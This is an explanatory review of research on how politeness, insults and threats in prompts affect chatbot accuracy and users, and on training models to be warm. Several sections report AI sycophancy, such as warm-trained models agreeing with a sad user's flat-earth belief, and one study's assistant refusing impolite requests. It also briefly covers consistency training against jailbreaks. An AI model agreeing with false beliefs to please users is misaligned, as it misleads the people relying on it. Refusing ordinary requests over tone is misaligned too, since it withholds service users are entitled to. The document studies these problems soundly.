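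The idea that manners could transfer between people and machines comes largely from early experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, in which a computer or a human programmer tutored participants and then evaluated their performance. Participants treated the computer as a social actor in its own right, not simply as a messenger for its programmer. These experiments show that people apply social habits from human contact to machines. Carry-over, the transfer of habits from machines to human contact, needs separate evidence.

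#### Adults

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to compare how polite they were in general with how polite they were to digital assistants. The researchers found no sign that ordering assistants around makes adults ruder to other people. They had expected to find that it does, according to BYU Marriott, the business school where Gaskin works.

A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17, in which differences in one kind of politeness account for 3% of the differences in the other. Burton and Gaskin could therefore have missed a weak link, especially if their measures were imprecise. Finding no link is still informative, because people who are courteous by nature should be courteous to both people and machines, which would likely produce some link even without carry-over. The result suggests that many adults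 have separate manners for machines.

Burton and Gaskin's result may not apply to today's chatbots. The Tribune reports that they thought adults did not personify the assistants of the time enough for their manners to carry over. Guingrich and Graziano also expect more carry-over when an AI seems to have a humanlike mind. If they are right, a chatbot that holds long conversations could affect people's manners more than Siri did in 2019.

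In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants had two and a half minutes to work with a partner to write a funny caption for a photo. Everyone's partner was GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person called Alex. Each participant then rated a caption by "Taylor", supposedly another participant, from 1 to 10.

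People who knew they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.24 means a randomly chosen person from the AI group would give a lower rating than one from the human group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

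Tey and colleagues attribute the harsher ratings to a demanding attitude that spread from the AI to Taylor. Participants were more demanding and less warm towards the AI than towards Alex, but not significantly less polite, so the experiment provides little evidence about insults. The result came from ordinary use of a chatbot, and if demandingness is the cause, users who never insult a chatbot could still judge the next person more harshly.

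The experiment also had no group that rated Taylor's caption without first working with a partner. Working with an AI may have made people harsher, or working with "Alex" may have made them more generous to other people. In the second case, chatting to an AI would do no harm in itself but would lack a benefit of human contact.

Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which Velez and colleagues had 184 people play a video game with a helpful partner. Some believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer. Afterwards, those who thought their partner was a person were more generous to a stranger. Again, believing they had a human partner may have made people kinder, without belief in a computer partner making anyone meaner.

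Tey and colleagues measured a judgement made within minutes, while Burton and Gaskin measured people's existing manners. Both results can be true if the effect fades quickly. Tey and colleagues ask how long it lasts, and suggest a "cool down" period between using an AI and making an important evaluation of a person. Neither study gives evidence that being rude to chatbots makes adults ruder to people in the long term, but neither followed anyone over time.

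#### Children

The evidence of imitation is stronger for children. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children aged five to ten a new habit. An animated character on a tablet, with lines supplied by a hidden researcher, told each child that it sometimes spoke too slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. The children then talked to a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher, all of whom slowed their speech at some point. The parents slowed their speech again later at home.

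| Conversation | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 77% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 55% |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 18% |

About 15 of the 22 children used the word with a parent in the laboratory, but only four used it with the researcher. It became a game with parents, whereas children often waited patiently for the researcher to finish, according to the University of Washington (2021). They always met the researcher last, so some may have lost interest. But more than half used the word again at home, which suggests that most remembered it and were choosing whom to use it with.

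The study shows that children can pick up a way of speaking from a machine in a few minutes and try it on people, but it doesn't show that they pick up rudeness. "Bungo" was new to them, so they had learned no rule against it, whereas a seven-year-old has usually been told many times not to say "stupid" to adults. The character also told the children to say "bungo", while few voice assistants ask users to insult them. Hiniker told GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

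Guingrich and Graziano cite a study of 18 families that offers evidence on lasting habits. Researchers followed the families for an average of 58 weeks, interviewed them and analysed recordings of what they said to their voice assistants. They reported that children gave loud, aggressive commands, and that this tone often spread to conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting when the parent didn't listen, because he thought that what worked on Google would work on a parent too.

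Of these studies, only this one followed anyone for months, and it found the harm that critics fear. But it had no comparison group without a voice assistant, and many children shout at parents who aren't listening. The parent's explanation was that the boy had learned that shouting gets a response from the device, which may not apply to typed prompts because they involve no raised voice. If typed insults affect how someone treats other people, the effect might be easier to find in their emails and text messages.

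### People whose usual style gets worse answers

If tone affects accuracy, people who don't change how they write will get better or worse answers depending on their habits. For two groups who use only very polite and neutral prompts, the difference is:

accuracy gap = difference in the share of very polite prompts × (very polite accuracy − neutral accuracy)

Suppose one group is very polite in 70% of its prompts and another in 20%. The shares differ by 50 percentage points, so the gap between the groups' results is half the tone effect. The table applies this calculation to four results from the Penn State tests. A minus sign means that the more polite group does worse.

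| Test | Very polite | Neutral | Gap for the more courteous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 questions, 2025 | 80.8% | 82.2% | −0.70 points |
| GPT-4o, the same questions, 2026 | 82.2% | 80.4% | +0.90 points |
| GPT-5-nano, 570 questions | 80.3% | 82.4% | −1.05 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 570 questions | 72.6% | 70.9% | +0.85 points |

The courteous group gets about one more question in a hundred right in two tests and about one fewer in the other two, which doesn't suggest that courteous people consistently get worse answers. The inequality would be larger if insults improved accuracy, because people willing to write them would have an advantage over everyone else. In the Penn State tests, the advantage from insults almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

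Dobariya and Kumar don't explain how hostile prompts would harm accessibility, but examples are easy to imagine. Someone who dictates prompts because they can't type would have to say the insults aloud, perhaps in a shared office, and a blind person whose screen reader reads text aloud would have to listen to them.

#### A second-language speaker

An engineer from Japan might write to a chatbot in English, "I am very sorry to trouble you. I have only a beginner's knowledge, but could you possibly tell me why this script stops?" Her American colleague might write, "Why does this script stop?"

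The apology in her prompt is a superficial cue, but a model could take her modest remark about her knowledge literally and leave out technical details she needs. Her style could therefore get her a worse answer even from a model that ignores tone.

She could leave out the courtesies, but that may be hard. Hiniker and colleagues note that language learners rely on set phrases, so a polite formula may be the wording she is surest of. If insults worked best, she would have to judge the force of words such as "gofer" in a foreign language, and might later misuse one with a person. Other learners may sound rude without meaning to because they know the English for "fix this" but not how to soften it, and they would get whatever results a rude tone produces.

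The tone experiments described so far did not measure any of this. Dobariya and Kumar note that their definitions of politeness may not cover cross-cultural differences. Yin and colleagues compared languages, but native speakers helped write their prompts, and a Japanese prompt by a native speaker differs from an English prompt by a Japanese learner.

In a direct test, researchers would give native speakers and learners the same tasks and let them write their own prompts. The researchers would then run each prompt twice, once as written and once with only the courtesies removed. Suppose native speakers got 84% of the tasks right with either version, while learners got 79% with their original prompts and 80% without the courtesies. Tone would then explain one point of the original five-point gap. The other four would come from differences such as vocabulary, grammar and missing details, and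 would remain even if the model ignored tone.

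## When accuracy and user well-being conflict, and when they do not

Dobariya and Kumar warned in 2025 of a trade-off between performance and user well-being. The warning combines a claim about models with a claim about people, and it depends on four premises:

1. Harsh wording makes the model more accurate.
2. No harmless wording does as well.
3. A person has to write or read the harsh text.
4. Writing or reading it harms that person or someone else.

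All four conditions must hold for a conflict to exist. If harsh wording doesn't improve accuracy, accuracy is no reason to use it. If a harmless wording helps just as much, people can use that instead. If nobody sees the harsh text, or seeing it does no harm, the accuracy gain doesn't conflict with well-being. When all four hold, whether harsh wording is worth using depends on the size of the accuracy gain and of the harm.

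### Objections and replies

On the 570-question test, insults and threats produced no significant gain in accuracy for three of the four models. A company usually uses one model, though, and could choose harsh prompts if they suit that model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 90.7% with threats and 89.4% with the bare questions. But each company would have to test its own model and repeat the test later, since the effect of courtesy on GPT-4o reversed within a few months.

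Harmless wording alone provides much of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the same test by Dobariya and Kumar, very polite prompts raised its score to 90.0%, about four questions out of 570 below its score with the threat. In the July test, the best harsh prompt beat the best harmless one by two questions for GPT-4o and by three or four for GPT-5-nano. Both Gemini models did best with the neutral prompt in that test.

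Some harmless changes to a prompt may improve accuracy far more than any insult. GPT-4o's score with neutral prompts rose from 81.3% in May to 87.8% in July, probably in large part because the July instructions included a request for step-by-step reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya also cite a 2025 study by Leviathan and colleagues, in which repeating the question within the prompt made models more accurate when they did not reason before answering.

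An insult might still improve accuracy beyond what these methods achieve. To show that, researchers would have to compare a rude request for reasoning with an equally clear polite one. They can't test every harmless wording, so they can't prove that none works as well as an insult, but anyone who recommends insults should at least have tried several harmless wordings first.

Most users don't have to write or read the harsh text if software adds it out of sight. An engineer may still come across it, but a product with a million users may have only a handful of engineers who read its prompts.

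The evidence that rude prompts harm the people who write them comes from related settings, such as staged rudeness between people, so the harm could be called speculative. But harm doesn't have to be lasting or measurable to matter. Someone who dislikes typing "you poor creature" feels some discomfort each time they do it, and even a little discomfort is too much if the insult doesn't improve the answer.

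### Right answers per hundred questions

An accuracy of 82.2% means about 82 right answers per hundred questions. The table uses this unit to show separately how much GPT-4o gained from removing courtesies and from adding insults.

| GPT-4o | 50 questions, 2025 | 570 questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers per hundred, very polite | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Right answers per hundred, neutral | 82.2 | 81.3 |
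| Right answers per hundred, very rude | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Change from dropping courtesy | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Change from adding insults | +2.6 | −0.1 |

In the 2025 data, users could have gotten 1.4 points of the four-point gain in accuracy by leaving out the courtesies, which harms nobody. Insults account for the other 2.6. At that rate, a person would need to write about 38 insults to get one more right answer. In the larger test, insults reduced the number of right answers by one per thousand questions, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

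When a right answer is very valuable, as with a question about a drug dose, it justifies more effort on harmless methods, such as asking for the reasoning and checking it against another source. Someone might think it also justifies an insult for a 2.6% better chance of a right answer, if the 2025 result were reliable, but the harmless methods are still available.

### Four cases

Users who insult a chatbot to get better answers write and read the harsh text themselves, so they bear most of any discomfort and can stop whenever they like. Other people may be affected if the user shares the conversation or becomes ruder to them as a result. This reasoning doesn't apply to users who swear out of frustration, because they aren't doing it for accuracy.

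A course that teaches employees to insult chatbots takes away much of that freedom. Some employees would never have written this way, and those who refuse may worry that their manager will think they are ignoring good advice. Colleagues who share prompts would also have to read the insults. Harm to people is more plausible here than in the other three cases, but the gain in accuracy is no larger. An employee who asks 20 questions a day would write 100 insults in a working week and get two or three more right answers according to the 2025 figures, or none according to the 2026 figures.

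When a developer hides a threat in a system prompt, most of the possible harm to users disappears, unless the threat also makes the replies colder or less helpful. The engineers who maintain the prompt still have to read the threat. Hiding it also raises a question of honesty, since a company that presents its assistant as a friendly colleague may not want customers to know about the threat. Hidden prompts can become public, as the Windsurf prompt did.

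Software that silently makes a polite prompt harsher also spares the user from writing or reading an insult. But if someone types "Could you please check this contract?" and the software sends "Check this contract or I will shut you down," the honesty problem is more serious than with a system prompt, because the company has attributed a threat to the user. If the model replies to the threat, the user won't understand why. An employer or AI provider who reads the logs could also blame the user for abuse, which matters more now that Anthropic has a rule against sustained cruelty towards Claude.

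Hiding the threats from users does not address the concern of people who think a language model could itself be harmed. Automation could make any such harm worse, because software can add a threat to millions of prompts without anyone getting tired or embarrassed. Possible harm to the model is a separate issue from the trade-off between accuracy and user well-being.

### When warmth in the model costs accuracy

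Developers can create the opposite conflict by training a model to be kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this at the University of Oxford and published the results in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions for GPT-4o. The researchers told it to preserve all factual details, but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to "a trusted friend". They checked the changes by comparing a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

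They then trained five models on the warm replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. They compared each warm model with its original version on medical exam questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made per hundred questions, averaged across models and tasks.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors per hundred |
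|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The drop in accuracy on plain questions is nearly three times the gain of 2.6 correct answers per hundred that insults seemed to produce in 2025, although the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

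Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in Oxford's announcement that warm training made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". This corresponds to the top of the range in the paper's abstract, where the increase in error is 10 to 30 percentage points. But on plain questions, the largest average increase across the four tasks was 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

#### Checking whether warmth was the cause

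Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, significantly so in 79% of the conditions tested. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. Directness, for example, could have helped the cold models.

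Neither shorter replies nor a general loss of ability explains the warm models' additional errors. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but the increase in errors was still 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss most of the problem. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

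#### How warm training differs from a polite prompt

A polite prompt only adds a few words to one request, whereas training a model to be warm changes its parameters and so affects its replies to everyone, including people who write curtly. The errors probably have different causes too. "Please" is irrelevant to a trivia question, but a model trained to comfort people may avoid contradicting them even when the right answer requires it. The accuracy gap between warm and original models was smallest when users expressed admiration or deference, so deference did not make this problem worse.

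A system prompt that asks for warmth falls between the two, because it affects every reply but doesn't change the model's parameters. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three original models such a prompt, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training. The largest drops were still 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama, both when users stated a false belief.

Unlike insults, warmth is supposed to benefit the user. But a sad user who gets a comforting, wrong answer about their medication may end up worse off than one who gets a cold, correct answer. Both sides of this trade-off affect the same person's well-being. The conflict is avoidable if developers can make a model warm without the additional errors.

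#### Criticism and attempts to repeat the result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data caused the declines. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. The conversations are long and varied, while the tests mostly consist of single factual questions. Training on such different material could make a model do worse on the tests, whatever the tone of the replies.

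The table gives the average change in accuracy across their three models, in percentage points, for three question sets that both teams used.

| Question set | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On average, warm replies lowered accuracy no more than unchanged ones did, but the effect varied by model. On trivia, warm replies lowered accuracy by 4 points more than unchanged replies did for Llama and Qwen, but by 9 points less for DeepSeek.

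These results are hard to reconcile with the Oxford experiment, where training on cold replies from the same conversations did little harm. Model size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas the Oxford team's cold models were Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any further training, which could hide an effect of warmth. Training the larger models on the unchanged replies would test this directly.

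Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself can lower accuracy in some settings. When a system prompt asked GPT-4o mini to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. This test involved no training, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the drop. However, the scoring looked for matching text, so chattier replies may have lost marks for their form. The model got its best trivia score with a prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional.

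The team also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm training on this set did much less damage to factual accuracy. But honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The team did not train a version with toneless replies on this set, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, likewise found that the side effects of warm training depend on how researchers build the data, and that a model can have fewer side effects and still be warm.

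The LessWrong forum post *emergent sycophancy*, by an independent researcher, describes a partial replication that did include a version trained on plain replies. Over ten-step conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly deluded, the warm version went along with the delusions most, the plain version less, and the cold version least. The test used only nine conversation scripts, and after reading the transcripts, the researcher found the models "more similar than different".

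The same researcher could not cleanly reproduce the Oxford result on false beliefs. When the user stated a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. Some TruthfulQA questions were also doubtful. One is about what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, and a grader could mark a model wrong for replying that people say it brings bad luck. The researcher did not have the Oxford team's code or data, so the replication could be flawed.

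#### The same conflict in current models

The models in these training experiments are old or small, but *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found a related conflict in eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user talked with each model for five exchanges and pushed for agreement or praise. A judge model scored sycophancy separately from coldness, defined as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared, or overriding their choices.

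The researchers compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first. For four models, they also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the percentage of conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of those four, that failed on each measure.

| System prompt | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
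| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 |

Putting accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic but raised their rates of coldness, significantly in five. The combined prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models without making them colder, though the accuracy-first prompt cut it further. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the combined prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well on conversations that others designed.

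## What designers and developers can do

If a model answers equally well whatever the tone of the prompt, users can't get better answers by insulting it, and being polite doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. Developers can measure how much tone affects the quality of a model's answers and train the model to reduce that effect. They can also change prompts before the model processes them, choose how an assistant replies to abuse, and set rules for users.

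### A test of tone robustness

Tone robustness is how little a model's results change when only the tone of the prompt changes. Each step below is standard practice in some kind of testing, but none of the tone studies described so far took all of them.

1. Collect at least 500 tasks that resemble the product's real use and have answers that a program or a trained person can mark. Remove faulty tasks, such as questions that refer to missing text.
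2. Write at least three prefixes for each tone, all of the same length and with the same instructions. Add three irrelevant sentences of that length as a control, and include the neutral prompt, which has no prefix.
3. Put the prefix where it would appear in actual use, and keep the system prompt and the model's settings the same throughout.
4. Send every version of every task at least five times, each time in a new conversation. Mix the tones in random order, so that a change in the provider's service affects all of them alike.
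5. Record refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers, and count output tokens.
6. For each task, average the results within each tone and subtract the average for the irrelevant sentences. Use these differences, one per task, for the statistical test.
7. Repeat the comparison for each wording, to check that a single phrase doesn't cause the whole effect.
8. Report the average across tones, the spread between the best and worst tones, and the score with the worst tone, each with a confidence interval.

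These examples of prefixes have ten words each:

| Condition | Prefix |
|---|---|
| Polite | "Could you please help me with the question below? Thanks." |
| Hostile | "Even a useless machine like you can answer the question." |
| Irrelevant | "The bus to the station stops outside the old bakery." |
| Neutral | None |

If the insult and the bus stop lower accuracy equally, tone isn't the cause.

The number of tasks determines how small an effect the test can detect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 17 points, which is within the range implied by the results of Cai and colleagues, a margin of error of ±2 points requires about 280 tasks, and a margin of ±1 point requires about 1,100. A developer who can collect only one answer per task and tone can use McNemar's test instead.

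The spread between the best and worst scores needs its own test, because some spread will appear even if tone has no effect. With 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 17, four equally good conditions would have a spread of about one point. To test a larger spread, a program can shuffle the tone labels within each task, recalculate the spread, and repeat this 10,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffled spreads are as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

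Two invented models show why the worst tone belongs in the report.

| Accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Irrelevant | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Polite | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| Hostile | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| Average | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| Spread | 2.8 points | 9.6 points |

Model B has the higher average, and it would also give more correct answers overall if 5% of prompts were hostile. But it does almost five points worse than Model A for angry users, many of whom are angry because the product has already failed them. A company that runs a complaints service might reasonably choose Model A.

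With 500 tasks, ten versions of each and five attempts per version, this test would need 25,000 replies. At 300 output tokens per reply and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the output would cost $75. Marking open-ended replies by hand would cost far more. The developer would have to pay these costs again whenever the model changes.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to keep its answer the same when a cue is added to the prompt. Chua and colleagues (2024) tested one form of it in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model first answers a prompt without the cue. A program then adds the cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and training makes the model more likely to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

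If the original answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the training reduces this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₘ)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt with the cue and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the cue has lowered the probability of each to 0.5. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.08. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32.

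Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the model is trained to match its own answer to the clean prompt. This keeps the method inexpensive, but if that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the error whatever the cue. The training makes answers more consistent, but it improves accuracy only where the cue was turning a right answer into a wrong one.

Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training against one of them reduced biased reasoning of that kind by 86% on tasks outside the training set. It also reduced the other eight biases by an average of 37%. This wider effect is encouraging for tone, since developers can't foresee every insult or compliment users will write. The method only works if there can be a version of the prompt without the cue. This rules out a bias towards the first option in a list, because every list has an order, but most insults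 are easy to delete while leaving the question intact.

Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the idea to flattery of users' opinions and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers compared training on the model's replies with training on its activations. In the second method, the model processes both versions of the prompt, and training reduces the squared difference between the activations for the text they share:

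loss = average of (activation with the cue − activation without it)²

The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Training on replies protected better against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Refusals matter for tone because a model that learned to refuse insulting prompts would not answer a rude person's harmless question, even if it seemed safer.

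The researchers also note that the model generates new training targets each time. Developers who train on replies written for an older model can pass on that model's weaknesses or its outdated rules about what to refuse.

Neither study measured how a courtesy or an insult in a prompt affects accuracy. A direct test would be to train a model on some polite and hostile prefixes, then run the tone-robustness procedure with prefixes not used in training. Only developers who can train a model can do this, which excludes most companies that build products on someone else's model.

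#### Tone that the model should notice

A user's tone sometimes carries useful information. A user might write, "I'm really scared, I've taken eight of these tablets since lunch. What's the maximum dose?" The maximum dose doesn't depend on whether the user is frightened, but this user needs to hear about emergency help first. A model that had learned to ignore all emotion might reply with only the maximum dose.

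Anger can be informative too. "For the third time, I said metric" tells the model that its last two corrections failed.

Developers can limit consistency training to tasks where tone is irrelevant to the answer, such as arithmetic. They can also include counterexamples where tone should change the reply, and test those separately. For requests that mix a factual question with distress, the training could require the facts to stay the same but let the rest of the reply vary. These precautions are plausible, but the two consistency studies did not test them on distressed users. The Oxford experiments show the opposite danger, since warm models made more errors when users expressed sadness.

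### Changing the prompt before the model answers

A developer who can't train the model can clean its input. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), at Meta, proposed System 2 Attention, named after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model first rewrites the prompt to include only the relevant material, then answers the rewritten prompt without access to the original.

In one test, trivia questions included a user's opinion about the answer. Llama 2 70B answered 62.8% correctly with the original prompts and 80.3% after the prompts were rewritten. It scored 82.0% on prompts that never contained the opinion, so rewriting recovered about nine-tenths of the loss. On school mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. These gains are weak evidence of how much rewriting would help with rudeness, because the added opinions and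 facts can mislead a model in ways that an insult does not.

*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024), a later study of mathematics problems, found that irrelevant sentences disrupted models' answers even though the models could often identify them when asked. It used a similar remedy, in which the model finds and filters out irrelevant material before solving the problem. Newer models that reason before they answer may do some of this without a separate step.

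Rewriting adds a second call to a model, which costs money and makes the user wait. It can also remove something that matters:

- "For the third time, you idiot, cancel the order, don't change it" may become "Cancel the order", which hides two failed attempts.
- An employee may ask whether a manager's email counts as bullying. The insults in the email are the evidence, and a rewriter that deletes them makes the question unanswerable.
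- An apology or an honorific may show how formal the reply should be, especially in Japanese.
- The rewriter may change a number or drop a "not".

Such errors can outweigh the benefit of rewriting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 10% of prompts contain an insult, that the insult lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%, and that rewriting restores it to 80%. Rewriting then gains two right answers per thousand prompts. If the rewriter also makes 1% of all prompts unanswerable, it loses about eight. Rewriting only the prompts that contain insults would reduce this loss to about one per thousand and leave a small net gain.

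A product that rewrites a user's request can show them the new version before sending it, which lets them catch mistakes. This also avoids the dishonesty of sending words in the user's name that they never saw. Checking the rewrite takes the user's time, however, so this step suits a long research task better than a quick question.

#### Forms in place of free text

Kumar told Fortune in 2025 that conversational interfaces have drawbacks and structured ones have some value. In a structured interface, the user fills in fields and the software builds the prompt from them. A form for an online shop might ask for the order number, what went wrong, and whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. Two customers who choose the same options send the model the same words, however they feel.

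A form can also spare second-language speakers from having to judge how polite to be, and it can include fields for details that an angry customer might leave out. In simulated customer service, missing details did more damage than anger. But a form fits only the problems its designer expected. Most products would need a free-text box for the rest, and what users typed there would again carry a tone. The tone studies did not compare forms with free text, so the benefit of forms is a reasonable guess.

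### Replying to abuse

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, compared three ways a voice assistant can respond to abuse: with empathy, by avoiding the subject or by counterattacking. They assigned each of 98 people in South Korea one kind of abuse (insults, threats or swearing) to use on three assistants in turn, one for each style. After each conversation, participants rated their anger, guilt and shame.

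Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two. Lower anger is good for the user. Guilt is harder to judge, because it may discourage further abuse but is also unpleasant. A designer who set out to cause it would be manipulating people. The participants were abusive because the experiment required it, so they had no real grievance for the assistant to address.

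In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) tested how a social chatbot on Amazon's Alexa could reply to members of the public who became offensive unprompted. They report that empathetic replies led fewer users to offend again than avoidance or counterattack did. Moving to a new topic also helped, as did using the person's name if they had given it. The best combination cut the share who offended again from 92% to 43%.

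A chatbot that helps with work can respond to an insult by moving on to the next step in the task. It can't change the subject entirely, because the user still wants the spreadsheet fixed. After "You useless thing, the total is wrong again," the assistant could reply, "That's frustrating. I left out row 14, and the corrected total is $2,310." The booking tests by Shim and colleagues suggest that long apologies are a poor substitute.

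Designers may want to teach people better manners as well as calm them down. In 2018, Amazon introduced Magic Word, an Alexa feature for children. When a child said "please", Alexa thanked them for asking nicely. A child who left it out still got an answer. Google released a similar feature, Pretty Please, the same year.

No one yet knows whether such features make children more polite to people. As with "bungo", children might say "please" to their parents but not to strangers. They could also learn that "please" makes the smart speaker say something nice.

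Adults may not welcome the same treatment. In *If You Ask Nicely* (2018), Bonfert and colleagues had 20 adults use an assistant called Eliza, which turned down impolite requests. They began to say "please" significantly more often, but many said afterwards that Eliza had no right to demand politeness, or criticized it for withholding a service. Thanking people burdens them less than refusing their requests, but an adult who uses a chatbot 50 times a day may soon tire of being thanked.

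### Anthropic's limits on abuse of Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some conversations in its consumer apps. According to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026), Claude may do this only after several failed attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asks it to. It should not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add messages to the closed conversation, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message to continue from there.

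On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule to go with this feature. Since 12 November, its *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The policy applies to people who use the company's apps, developers who use its models through an API (a connection between programs), customers of cloud providers, and users of other companies' products that contain Claude.

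Anthropic listed the exceptions to its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude in its announcement, not beside the rule in the policy. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic said the rule covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It excludes ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. The company has published no full definition of abuse, so it is unclear whether the rule covers some cases.

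| Case | Likely status under the rule |
|---|---|
| A user swears after the third wrong answer | Allowed, as ordinary frustration |
| A researcher sends 10,000 insulting prompts to measure accuracy | Allowed, as research |
| A novelist writes a scene in which someone torments a robot | Allowed, as a dark creative theme |
| A user insults Claude for hours with no other aim | Prohibited |
| An app adds a threat to every prompt because its developer thinks this improves answers | Unclear |

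The app's threats are certainly sustained, and their purpose is to improve accuracy. Whether they are needless depends partly on whether they do so. A developer who had never tested them against a plain prompt would have a weak defence for using them.

Anthropic says it will still enforce the rule mainly by ending conversations. According to Tom's Guide, this feature works on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Developers who reach Claude through other software may therefore face only the policy's general penalties, which range from a warning to slower, limited, suspended or terminated access. Anthropic has not said that occasional swearing could lead to a ban.

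The immediate effect on users is small, since they can reopen the subject in a new chat. Ending a conversation by mistake could still harm someone who is rude because they are in distress, which is why the exception for imminent harm matters. Anthropic's announcements include no figures on how often Claude ends a conversation wrongly or on whether users behave better afterwards.

#### Why Anthropic considers the welfare of its models

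The policy gives no reason for the ban, but Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes at length Anthropic's reason for the earlier feature. Anthropic wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and other language models, but wanted to find low-cost ways to reduce risks to their welfare, "in case such welfare is possible". It considered letting models leave distressing conversations to be one of them.

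The argument does not require Claude to be conscious. It can be written as a comparison:

probability that the model can be harmed × harm avoided > cost of the precaution

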